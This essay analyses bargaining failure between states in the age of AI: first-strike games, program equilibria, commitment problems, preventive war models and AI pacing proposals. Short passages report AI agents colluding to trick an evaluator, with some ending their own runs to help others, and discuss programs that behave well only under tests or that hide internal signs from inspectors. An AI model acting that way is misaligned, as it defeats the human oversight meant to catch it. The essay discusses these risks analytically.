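States face the gunslingers' problem when attacking first greatly improves the odds of winning. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and p_s its chance if B does. A will keep a settlement only if its share x is larger than p_f − c_A, which is what it expects from a surprise attack. B will keep it only if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p_s − c_B, which means x is smaller than p_s + c_B. A settlement therefore holds by itself only if x is between p_f − c_A and p_s + c_B. This range is narrower than the ordinary bargaining range by p_f − p_s, the advantage of striking first.

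If fighting costs each side 0.1, the odds are even and neither side gains by striking first, both sides will accept any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize. Now suppose that whoever strikes first has a 65% chance of winning, so p_f = 0.65 and p_s = 0.35. A will attack unless it has more than 0.55 of the prize, and B will attack unless A has less than 0.45, so no division satisfies both. The table shows what each side can expect if they agree to share the prize equally and then each decide whether to attack.

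| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.25, B 0.55 |
| A attacks | A 0.55, B 0.25 | A 0.40, B 0.40 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and expect 0.40, although peace would have given each of them 0.50.

This commitment problem arises only if striking first improves a state's odds of winning. If new weapons merely made a state's losses smaller when attacking than when defending, they would narrow the range of settlements both sides prefer to war, but Fearon finds that they would not create a commitment problem. Weapons might also make both total victory and total defeat more likely. States that care most about survival would then find war less attractive, which could widen the range.

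In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. Fearon points out that this fails if the victim of a surprise attack may not survive to retaliate, however long the game might have lasted. A longer future can even make an attack more tempting. Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year, and a war costs each side 1 but gives the winner the whole prize from then on. If A has a 65% chance of winning by surprise attack, then over ten years it can expect 5 from sharing equally and 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 from attacking. Over twenty years it can expect 10 from sharing and 13 − 1 = 12 from attacking.

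Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons. They worried about a first strike only late in the crisis, and even then they saw political disadvantages in being the attacker. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages more often worsen other causes of war by narrowing the range of settlements both sides would accept. AI could make the extreme case more plausible if, for example, it allowed a cyberattack that left the victim unable to respond.

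### Programs that read each other

Agents that can inspect each other's decision procedures may be able to escape this dilemma without a sheriff. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed games in which each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that another program can read. In the first-strike game, A and B could each submit a program that holds back if the other program's text is identical to its own, and attacks otherwise. This keeps the peace for the following reasons:

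1. If both players submit this program, the texts match. Both programs hold back, and each player gets 0.50.
2. If A submits anything else, the texts differ, so B's program attacks.
3. The best A can then do is attack as well, which gives it 0.40.
4. A therefore has no reason to submit a different program, and neither does B.

Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. It holds even if the players meet only once and nobody can retaliate later. A surprise attack no longer benefits A, because A cannot choose to attack without changing the text that B's program reads.

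The same method works in other games with any number of players. Everyone submits a program that lists the agreed actions and, for each player, the harshest punishment the others could impose if that player submitted a different program. Tennenholtz proved that an agreement can be an equilibrium if it gives every player at least as much as that player would get under this punishment.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) generalised the idea to conditional commitments of any kind, including contracts and instructions to a representative. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is otherwise aggressive. If the lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one is never worse than the alternatives. If both spouses do so, their lawyers cooperate.

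Conditional promises can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices would make both advertisements true. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each commitment respond to the other side's commitment rather than to the resulting action. They allow only commitments that specify a definite action in every case.

They also show how two players can draw lots without a trusted third party. Each secretly chooses a number between 0 and 1. They then reveal the numbers, add them and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If one player chooses at random, the other cannot influence the result.

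Kalai and colleagues proved that players who can make conditional commitments can reach any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself. In the first-strike game, B can hold A down to 0.4 by attacking, and A can do the same to B. Any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 can therefore be an equilibrium, including all the deals that the first-strike advantage had eliminated.

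The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, that their commitments can respond to each other, and that nobody can escape a commitment. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. They leave open what players could achieve if they could only partly observe each other's commitments. The theorem also does not select one outcome from the many it permits. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with many contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The two can discuss which one to sign, but they may prefer different ones.

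### Cooperation between different programs

Tennenholtz's program would attack an equally peaceful program with one extra space in its text. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposed a program that usually does whatever its opponent would do against it, much as tit for tat copies an opponent's last move. DiGiovanni and Clifton's simulating programs extend this idea to players with private information. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) proves that programs relying on simulation cannot achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem covers unless they share a source of randomness.

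In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues instead studied programs that prove theorems about each other. For example, a program might cooperate only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program will cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if one can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then one can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists. Later work showed that two copies cooperate even if each can search only for proofs up to some length, as long as the limit is high enough.

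Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analysed how the cautious program plays against a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will cheat. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "cheat" swapped, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that two such programs must take opposite actions. The cautious program can't be cheated, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will too. So the trusting program cooperates and the cautious one cheats it, though neither has made a mistake in its reasoning. A state that held back unless it could prove that an attack was coming might be vulnerable in the same way.

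Some facts about a program may also be too hard to prove. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular opponent. This program would cooperate with the cautious program, but the cautious program may not be able to prove that within its limit. Whether it can depends on an unsolved problem about proof length. A more intelligent search would not help if no short enough proof exists.

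AI systems can already do much of the checking of such results. Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind the paper. But the paper covers only programs a few lines long, which are far simpler than anything that could run an army.

### Experiments with language models

Language models can analyse programs where formal proof would fail. In a 2013 tournament, programs received each other's code before playing. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls that attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three entrants ignored it and played randomly.

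Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless characters, so it was not just relying on descriptive labels. The models did worse on strategies that used randomness.

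Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. Each program could read its opponent's code, and the agents could revise their programs between matches. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not substantially outscore them. The honest agents lost a few points to the others.

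The researchers also calculated which kind of agent would spread if higher scores led to more copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. Readable code therefore made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. After the first match, the agents also relied less on reading code during play and more on what their opponents had already done. States deciding whether to launch a decisive first strike would have no such record to learn from.

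In Glass's experiment, the players' strategies were short documents in ordinary English. One player at a time could share a sum of money equally or take all of it, and a language model made the choice by reading both players' strategies and applying that player's. The most successful of the nine strategies shared only with players that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last. Two other language models each agreed with at least 78 of the first model's 81 decisions.

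If two players each share only when the other would, their strategies are consistent with both mutual sharing and mutual taking. The model that judged the game chose sharing, but Glass notes that the strategies did not determine this choice, so two real rivals could not count on it.

### Is the program on display the one that will act?

In both experiments, the organisers made sure that each player acted on the strategy its opponent had read. Tennenholtz likewise imagines a computer that runs both programs. Rival states have no such computer, so A could show B a peaceful program, then run one that attacks and get 0.55 instead of 0.50.

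Duclaux and colleagues prove that readable programs can lose their benefit when players can disguise what they will run. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. If players do not choose their programs at random, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game without readable programs. In the first-strike game, this means both sides attack. Better reasoning would not change this, because each side lacks evidence about which program the other will run.

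B could try to inspect the hardware that runs A's program, but A might have other copies elsewhere, including offline ones set to start on a certain date. A digital signature can prove who supplied a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file controls any weapons.

A jointly built computer could run both programs and control both sides' forces. But like any joint enforcer, it would offer no protection until it was in place, and each side might gain by attacking before then.

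Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, avoid the need to read code, which they think may be impractical. In their system, each agent proposes an action and sees what the others propose. If every agent accepts the joint plan, the environment makes them carry it out. Agents trained this way cooperated more successfully than agents trained by several other methods. But because the environment enforces the plan, the experiment shows only that agents can learn to use enforcement. It doesn't show that they can do without it.

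Even an authentic AI program binds a state only in the decisions the program controls. A government could show that its military AI will never strike first and still order its officers to attack, or retrain the AI the next day. To make the commitment binding, leaders would have to give up the power to overrule the AI.

### How good does inspection have to be?

Imperfect inspection may be enough to deter an attack. Suppose B inspects A's program and attacks only if it finds a plan to attack. If the inspection detects a hidden plan with probability v, A can expect 0.40v + 0.55(1 − v), or 0.55 − 0.15v, from hiding one. Since A gets 0.50 by being peaceful, hiding a plan benefits A only if v is less than one third. An inspection could therefore miss almost two thirds of hidden plans and still deter A from making one.

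B must detect a larger share of hidden plans if striking first brings a greater advantage or if inspection produces false alarms. If the side that strikes first has a 90% chance of winning, B must detect more than 75% of hidden plans to make peace A's better choice. If the first strike gives a 65% chance, as before, but false alarms lead B to attack a peaceful A 10% of the time, A can expect only 0.475 from being peaceful, and B must detect more than half of hidden plans.

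Experiments by Duclaux and colleagues support the same conclusion. They gave simple programs varying amounts of information about their opponents in a prisoner's dilemma. With small exceptions, more information increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread.

But A may know how the inspection works and design its plan to escape detection. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing a program only by observing its behaviour. The program could behave peacefully in every situation the testers try and attack in another. Tests can deter this only if the program cannot distinguish a real opportunity from a test, and leading AI models often recognise tests. A system with its own sources of military intelligence might be especially hard to convince that a simulated chance to win a war was real.

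Examining a system's internal workings could expose plans that it never reveals in tests. This is much easier with a short program than with a neural network, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found 88% accuracy only for readable code that nobody had written to deceive the model inspecting it. Asking an AI system about its intentions produces only cheap talk unless inspectors can check the answer against something the system cannot control. If a developer knows which internal signs the inspectors look for, it may be able to train a system that does not show them.

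### How commitments can cause a war

Even if inspection worked perfectly, the two sides could bind themselves to incompatible demands. In the $100 game, war is worth $30 to each player. Suppose each can bind itself to demand either $65 or $35 before it knows what the other has done. If one demands $65 and the other $35, each gets what it demanded. If both demand $35, they split the remaining $30 and get $50 each. If both demand $65, they fight and get $30 each.

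Let q be the chance that the other player demands $65. Demanding $65 is worth 65(1 − q) + 30q, and demanding $35 is worth 50(1 − q) + 35q. The higher demand is better if q is less than 75%. If each player thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will make the higher demand, both will make it. They will then fight and get $30 each, although each made the best choice given its beliefs.

Each player also has a reason to commit first. If B learns that A has irrevocably demanded $65, B does better to accept $35 than to fight for $30. If both sides can commit quickly, they may therefore make demands before they have thought them through.

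*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents that make commitments over time. Before bargaining, each decides what to commit to, when, and how much to find out about the other's commitments first. An agent can also spend this time thinking or developing new ways to commit. Bargaining begins once each knows which program the other has bound itself to use. They then either agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones, in which case each does what its program specifies for failed bargaining.

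These programs can be conditional. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands the whole resource if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. Bob would therefore lose if Alice's program could prove that his would give in.

An agent might also choose not to learn what the other side has committed to. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet commit to it. Bob could commit to a high demand in the meantime, expecting her to adjust once she hears of it. Alice can remove his reason to do this by blocking her own access to that information. But Bob might do the same, and each might then make a demand the other will not accept.

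DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents can predict each other well enough to reach an equilibrium. This is the main difference from Tennenholtz and from Kalai and colleagues, who study only equilibria. In DiGiovanni's model, agents have no private information and every commitment is fully credible. The model leaves out reputation, third parties and AI developers' choices, and it can't be used to estimate how often agents would clash.

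Actors with peaceful intentions can still clash. In Glass's tournament, two strategies that rewarded cooperation took money from each other. One punished players that shared with everyone, because their sharing made it profitable for others to take. The other protected those players and punished anyone who exploited them.

### When partly credible threats are worse

Clifton and his co-authors warn that making commitments somewhat more credible could increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect credibility would prevent them. They say that game-theoretic modelling by their own organisation supports this, but they do not present the modelling.

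Suppose A and B would normally split the $100 equally, but A can bind itself to fight unless it gets $65. If B believes the commitment is real, it gives in. If B thinks A is bluffing, it refuses and they fight, which leaves each with an expected $30. A makes the threat only if it expects more than the $50 it would get otherwise.

| Chance that B believes A | A's expected payoff from the threat | Does A make it? | Chance of war |
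|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $44 | No | 0% |
| 60% | $51 | Yes | 40% |
| 80% | $58 | Yes | 20% |
| 100% | $65 | Yes | 0% |

A small improvement in A's ability to prove its commitments, from just below 57% to just above it, raises the chance of war from zero to about 43%. Further improvement reduces the risk, but B ends up with $35 instead of $50. Tools that let AI systems prove their commitments could therefore do harm before they become reliable, and in this example even reliable tools help only the side making threats. The result would be different if B could also bind itself to refuse threats and A knew this before making one.

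Agreements between AI systems may also be bad for people. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation partly because AI agents that are supposed to check each other might collude instead. They cite reports of agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for the others. Making AI systems more transparent to each other could help them keep the peace, but it could also help them evade human oversight.

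### Remedies for clashing demands

Clifton and his co-authors suggest that agents could commit in advance to another round of bargaining if their demands clash, and to a further round if that fails. But an easy second chance removes the reason to demand less in the first round. If two demands of $65 led to an equal split instead of war, both players would always demand $65 rather than $35, because even a clash would give them $50 each. The dispute would then move to the next round, where they could again make incompatible commitments about how to settle it.

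Another remedy they cite is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for agents that disagree about what is fair. An agent accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. Suppose B thinks an equal split is fair and A demands $65. If B accepts with 55% probability and otherwise fights, A expects 0.55 × $65 + 0.45 × $30 = $49.25, which is less than the $50 it would get from an equal split. If A demands only $52 because its idea of fairness differs slightly, B can accept 90% of the time without making the demand profitable. Small disagreements then rarely lead to war, but large ones still often do.

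Safe Pareto improvements, an idea from Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, are meant to make a clash less harmful without changing the demands. The two sides let their programs bargain as if a clash meant a war that leaves each side with $30, but bind themselves to replace the war with something less destructive, worth perhaps $40 to each. Whatever the programs demand, neither side does worse than before, and both do better if the demands clash. The sides do not have to predict each other's demands or agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni considers such methods among the most promising ways to reduce conflict between AI systems.

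This works only if the programs ignore the milder outcome when they choose their demands. A program that took it into account would always demand $65, since even a guaranteed clash would leave it with $40, more than the $35 it would get by conceding. Each side therefore has to verify how the other's program makes decisions and what it will do if they disagree. Clifton and his co-authors say that the version they cite relies on strong abilities to commit and disclose, so rivals that cannot prove which program they are running could not use it.

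A related proposal is to give an AI system a surrogate goal by designing it to react to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, just as it would to a threat against what its overseers value. If the threatener then carried out its threat, it would simulate clouds instead of doing real damage. But a threatener would switch to the harmless target only if it believed the threat would work equally well, and it might still prefer the original target if it wanted to cause harm for its own sake.

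## Can bargains keep up with fast shifts in power?

A settlement that both sides accept today may not last if one of them is growing stronger. The other may then start a preventive war. Powell shows that this can happen even if both sides know exactly how the odds will change.

Unequal growth alone does not explain a preventive war. As Fearon points out, a rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions. The declining state has little reason to fear an attack later, since war will still be costly and both sides will still prefer some settlements to fighting. It mainly fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, because the rising state can promise to keep offering today's terms but will later do better by demanding new ones.

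### What the rising side can offer

In Powell's model, A and B share a prize that yields a benefit worth 1 every year. Both value next year's benefit at δ times this year's, so all the benefits from now on are worth V = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). (Powell calls this total B.) If δ is 0.95, V is 20.

Either side can go to war in any year t. The winner keeps the whole prize for good, but the war permanently destroys a share d of it. If A's chance of winning is p, A can expect M_A(t) = p(1 − d)V from fighting in year t, and B can expect M_B(t) = (1 − p)(1 − d)V.

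Suppose that A will be stronger next year. To prevent an attack now, A has to offer B at least M_B(t), and there is a limit to what it can credibly offer:

1. This year, A can give B at most the whole year's benefit, which is worth 1.
2. From next year on, A will never accept less than M_A(t+1), because it could get that by fighting. B can therefore count on at most V − M_A(t+1), which is worth δ[V − M_A(t+1)] today.
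3. A's best believable offer is the sum of these, 1 + δ[V − M_A(t+1)]. Since 1 + δV = V, this equals V − δM_A(t+1).
4. B attacks if M_B(t) is larger than V − δM_A(t+1).

Rearranging the last inequality and subtracting M_A(t) from both sides gives Powell's condition for war:

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left side measures how much A's power grows from one year to the next, and the right side is what the two parties save by not fighting. Bargaining fails when the left side is larger.

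For example, let δ = 0.95 and d = 0.2, and suppose A's chance of winning is 50% this year and 80% from next year on. B can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 from fighting now. Next year A could expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 12.8 from a war, which leaves at most 7.2 for B. Even if A gives up the entire prize this year, B gets no more than 1 + 0.95 × 7.2 = 7.84 from peace, so B attacks. A also expects only 8 from this war, but it would have had 12 if it could have made a binding promise to leave B with 8.

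If A's chance rises from p to p + Δ and stays there, the condition becomes (1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d. For very patient sides, whose δ is close to 1, this simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d. With d = 0.2, any jump of more than 0.25 in A's chance of winning then leads to war. For the jump of 0.3 in the example, war occurs only if δ is above 0.9375. A less patient B would care more about getting the whole prize this year and would accept the deal.

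Thinking further ahead therefore makes this kind of war more likely. An AI system with goals for the distant future might have a stronger reason to attack a rising rival than a politician who cares mostly about the next election.

The condition is enough to cause war, but war can also occur without it. It assumes that A, once strong, takes only the 64% of the prize that it could get by fighting and leaves B the rest. If B thinks A will instead keep the whole gain from avoiding war, B expects only 16%, and a much smaller jump in A's power can make B attack.

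### Spreading the same shift over time

Suppose instead that A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80% in equal yearly steps. A can let B have the whole prize in each year of the transition, so a longer transition lets A give B more in advance. If the rise takes k years, A's eventual 64% of the prize is worth δ^k × 0.64 of V today. B needs 0.4 of V to prefer peace, so a bargain is possible if δ^k × 0.64 is no more than 0.6.

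The table shows the smallest whole number of years that meets this requirement. The last column repeats the calculation for a rise from 50% to 95%.

| Weight on next year (δ) | Years needed for a rise to 80% | Years needed for a rise to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.98 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 24 |

These figures are minimums, because few states would give up everything in dispute for years. But they show why speed matters. The final balance of power is the same whether A rises in one year or seven, but only the slower rise gives the two sides time to compensate for it.

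The more war would destroy, the larger the jump in power the sides can bargain over. For very patient sides, the limit is d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the limit is 25 percentage points, and if new weapons cut the damage to a tenth, it falls to about 11. If war would destroy half the prize, the limit is 100 points. The odds cannot rise by more than that, so no jump could meet Powell's condition.

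Powell finds the same mechanism in the gunslingers' problem. A side that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to shoot first, which suddenly shifts the odds.

He also describes how war can start without any shift in power. Suppose A and B are equally strong and share the prize equally. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each expects 50% of it from peace and 40% from fighting. But if each must spend more than 10% of the prize every year on deterring the other, both do better to fight once and end the expense. A long AI race in which each side had to match the other's spending could have this effect.

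### Russia's growth and Finland's islands

Fearon uses Germany in 1914 as an example of a preventive motive. German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could press harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. German and Austrian leaders thought this pressure might break up the empire.

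Russia would have gained by promising restraint in the Balkans if the promise had prevented a war, but nobody could have enforced it. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a bolder Russian policy, so even a Russian government that did not want to conquer anyone would have been tempted to adopt such a policy.

The case is not a clean test of the theory, because German leaders also misjudged their opponents and believed that attacking first would give them an advantage. Either could have contributed to war even if they had not feared Russian growth. The shift was also gradual, since Russia's main rearmament programme was not due to finish until about 1917. In the example above, a 30-point shift over three years leaves room for a bargain if δ is 0.95 but not if it is 0.98.

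In some disputes the concession itself would shift power. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to give up some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, Finland refused partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more. Stalin could not credibly promise to stop there, and he had just imposed his terms on the Baltic states. The Soviet Union invaded in November. Under the peace treaty of March 1940, Finland gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, and many Soviet soldiers had died in the war.

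Powell's analysis limits how much this mechanism can explain. If each concession shifts the odds only slightly, the weaker side can lose ground step by step without ever preferring to fight. War follows if a single concession shifts them sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell calculates that the shift has to be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the threshold is again 25 percentage points.

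Losing a few islands would probably not have changed Finland's odds by that much. Its refusal is easier to understand if Finnish leaders were also unsure how much Stalin wanted, which is a problem of private information. By contrast, the off-switch in the earlier example from Goldstein's argument cut the AI side's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, well above the limit.

### Transferring or limiting the sources of strength

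If a promise about future behaviour is not believable, the two sides can bargain over future power instead. In Fearon's remedy, the rising side transfers some of the sources of its strength to its rival, or limits them. Suppose A shares enough technology with B to keep its own chance of winning from rising above 70%. That chance then rises by only 20 points, so B prefers a settlement if both sides are very patient and d = 0.2. A will be able to claim 56% of the prize instead of 64%, but this is still more than the 40% it would expect from a war now.

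Sources of strength in AI include chips, data centres, trained models and research methods. A limit on computing power is still a promise, because a state could build more data centres later. Handing over a trained model or a research method is more binding, since the giver cannot take it back, but the recipient could misuse it or let it leak to others. The giver could also regain its lead with the next model, so one transfer might not be enough.

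A treaty could penalise a state for breaking a limit, but *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that the penalty must still deter the state after its power has grown. If AI made the United States vastly richer, a fine that looks enormous today might become trivial. Public promises are similarly hard to enforce, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be strong enough to do so.

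The paper therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival, even if a later government wanted to. These would have to be permanent only if the American lead were permanent. If China expected to catch up within ten years, for example, a ten-year guarantee might be enough to make a preventive attack unattractive.

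### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of guarantees. Its central idea is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that if any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks to ruin a training run, then bomb data centres if those failed. The strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and strengthening a country's own AI industry.

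Unlike a promise, MAIM's threat of sabotage may be believable even if the state making it has no way to bind itself. A state that expects to lose badly from a rival's rise already has a reason to interfere. If the rising state expects its project to fail, it may accept limits instead. Sabotage would also be much less destructive than a war.

But the weaker side must detect the bid in time. A better algorithm running in an ordinary data centre might give little warning, and faster progress would leave less time to decide. Sabotage also only delays the shift, so the weaker side might have to attack repeatedly. And if an attack would do the attacker little harm, even a small expected shift may be worth preventing. A state that used sabotage to avoid one large war could therefore start many smaller conflicts, any of which might escalate.

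In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that a state cannot easily deter cyberattacks or sabotage by threatening to retaliate if it may be unable to identify the attacker. He discusses two alternatives: protecting AI facilities so that attacks are likely to fail, and offering rivals transparency or shared technology so that they have less reason to attack. Better protection would make preventive attacks less useful, but it would also weaken MAIM, which depends on AI projects being easy to sabotage.

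*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a system in which great powers control AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also emphasise resilience, but their strategy does not aim to win or slow the race. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. If this reduced the military effect of a rival's breakthrough, it would also reduce the shift in the odds, regardless of the pace of AI research.

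Researchers disagree about how likely preventive attacks are. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and Burdette and Demelash at the low end. In their work for the RAND research institute, Burdette and Demelash found that the risk depends heavily on what leaders believe. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, but keeping them ignorant has obvious dangers too.

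### How quickly is the balance shifting?

The risk of preventive war depends on how the balance of power between rivals is changing. If two states' AI systems improve equally fast and this affects their forces in the same way, neither state has to fear falling behind. Rapid improvement in AI is therefore not enough to show that a dangerous shift in power is under way.

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

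METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, making roughly two years of past progress in one year (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

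Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in November that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in its recent gains. The two companies may differ in how much AI helps them, or only in how they measure progress. If AI does help one of them more, that company could pull ahead. But both are American, so the comparison is little help in judging the balance between the United States and China.

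Further acceleration could shorten the time for bargaining much further. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In the table above, a one-year rise to 80% leaves room for a bargain only if δ is 0.90, and a one-year rise to 95% leaves no room at any δ shown.

Even the present uncertainty about the pace of AI progress could matter. Suppose that military power keeps pace with AI capabilities, and that a 30-point shift in military odds would have taken six years at the earlier rate of progress. The shift would take about five and a half years if progress were 1.1 times as fast, and about two years if it were 2.9 times as fast. If δ is 0.98, two patient states could bargain over the slower shift but not the faster one.

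A rival government would find it hard to tell which case it was in. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Such secrecy may slow competitors, but it also makes the worst case harder for a government to rule out.

Fearon expects military power to lag behind AI capabilities, and he also doubts that a conventional advantage would matter much between nuclear powers. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. AI could improve a state's conventional forces without making it care more about the dispute, so it might gain little advantage when a nuclear-armed rival's survival was at stake. Fearon thinks AI could still help a state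 seize territory of marginal value. The fears that motivate preventive war would then be most reasonable in disputes that neither side would risk a nuclear war to win.

### Would a waiting period be long enough?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems building their successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

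How much a wait would slow progress depends on how often new models appear. Suppose a company now produces a much stronger model every 120 days and is improving at twice its earlier rate. If all progress stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would reduce the rate to about 1.8 times the earlier one, a 60-day wait to 1.3 times, and a 90-day wait to 1.1 times. The 90-day wait would almost cancel the acceleration, while Anthropic's wait would make little difference.

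The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Waiting would also space out the jumps in capability without shrinking them. If a new model would raise a state's chance of winning a war by 30 percentage points, keeping it out of AI research for 90 days would not change that, unless the state also kept the model from its armed forces.

Amodei proposed the wait mainly to keep AI systems under control, not to prevent war between states. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well. The extra time could also matter for bargaining. At δ = 0.95, spreading a 30-point shift over two years instead of one makes a settlement possible, but at δ = 0.99 it does not.

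The effect on the balance of power also depends on who waits. If American companies wait and Chinese companies do not, China has less reason to fear falling further behind, but the United States may begin to fear losing its lead. If companies in both countries wait equally, the countries' relative position should change more slowly, and neither has to give up an advantage without getting something in return.

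### Who could enforce a slower pace between states?

A government can require every company in its country to wait. Anthropic's choice of 14 days instead of the recommended 60 to 90 suggests that such a law may be necessary, since a company that waits longer than its competitors risks falling behind. No government can impose the same rule on both the United States and China.

In his September essay, Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to each frontier company. He considers these evaluators essential for verifying any agreement on pace. He also calls for coordination among democratic countries and, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. He opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China. According to *On Dario's Second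 Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also supports three bills as ways to restrain China.

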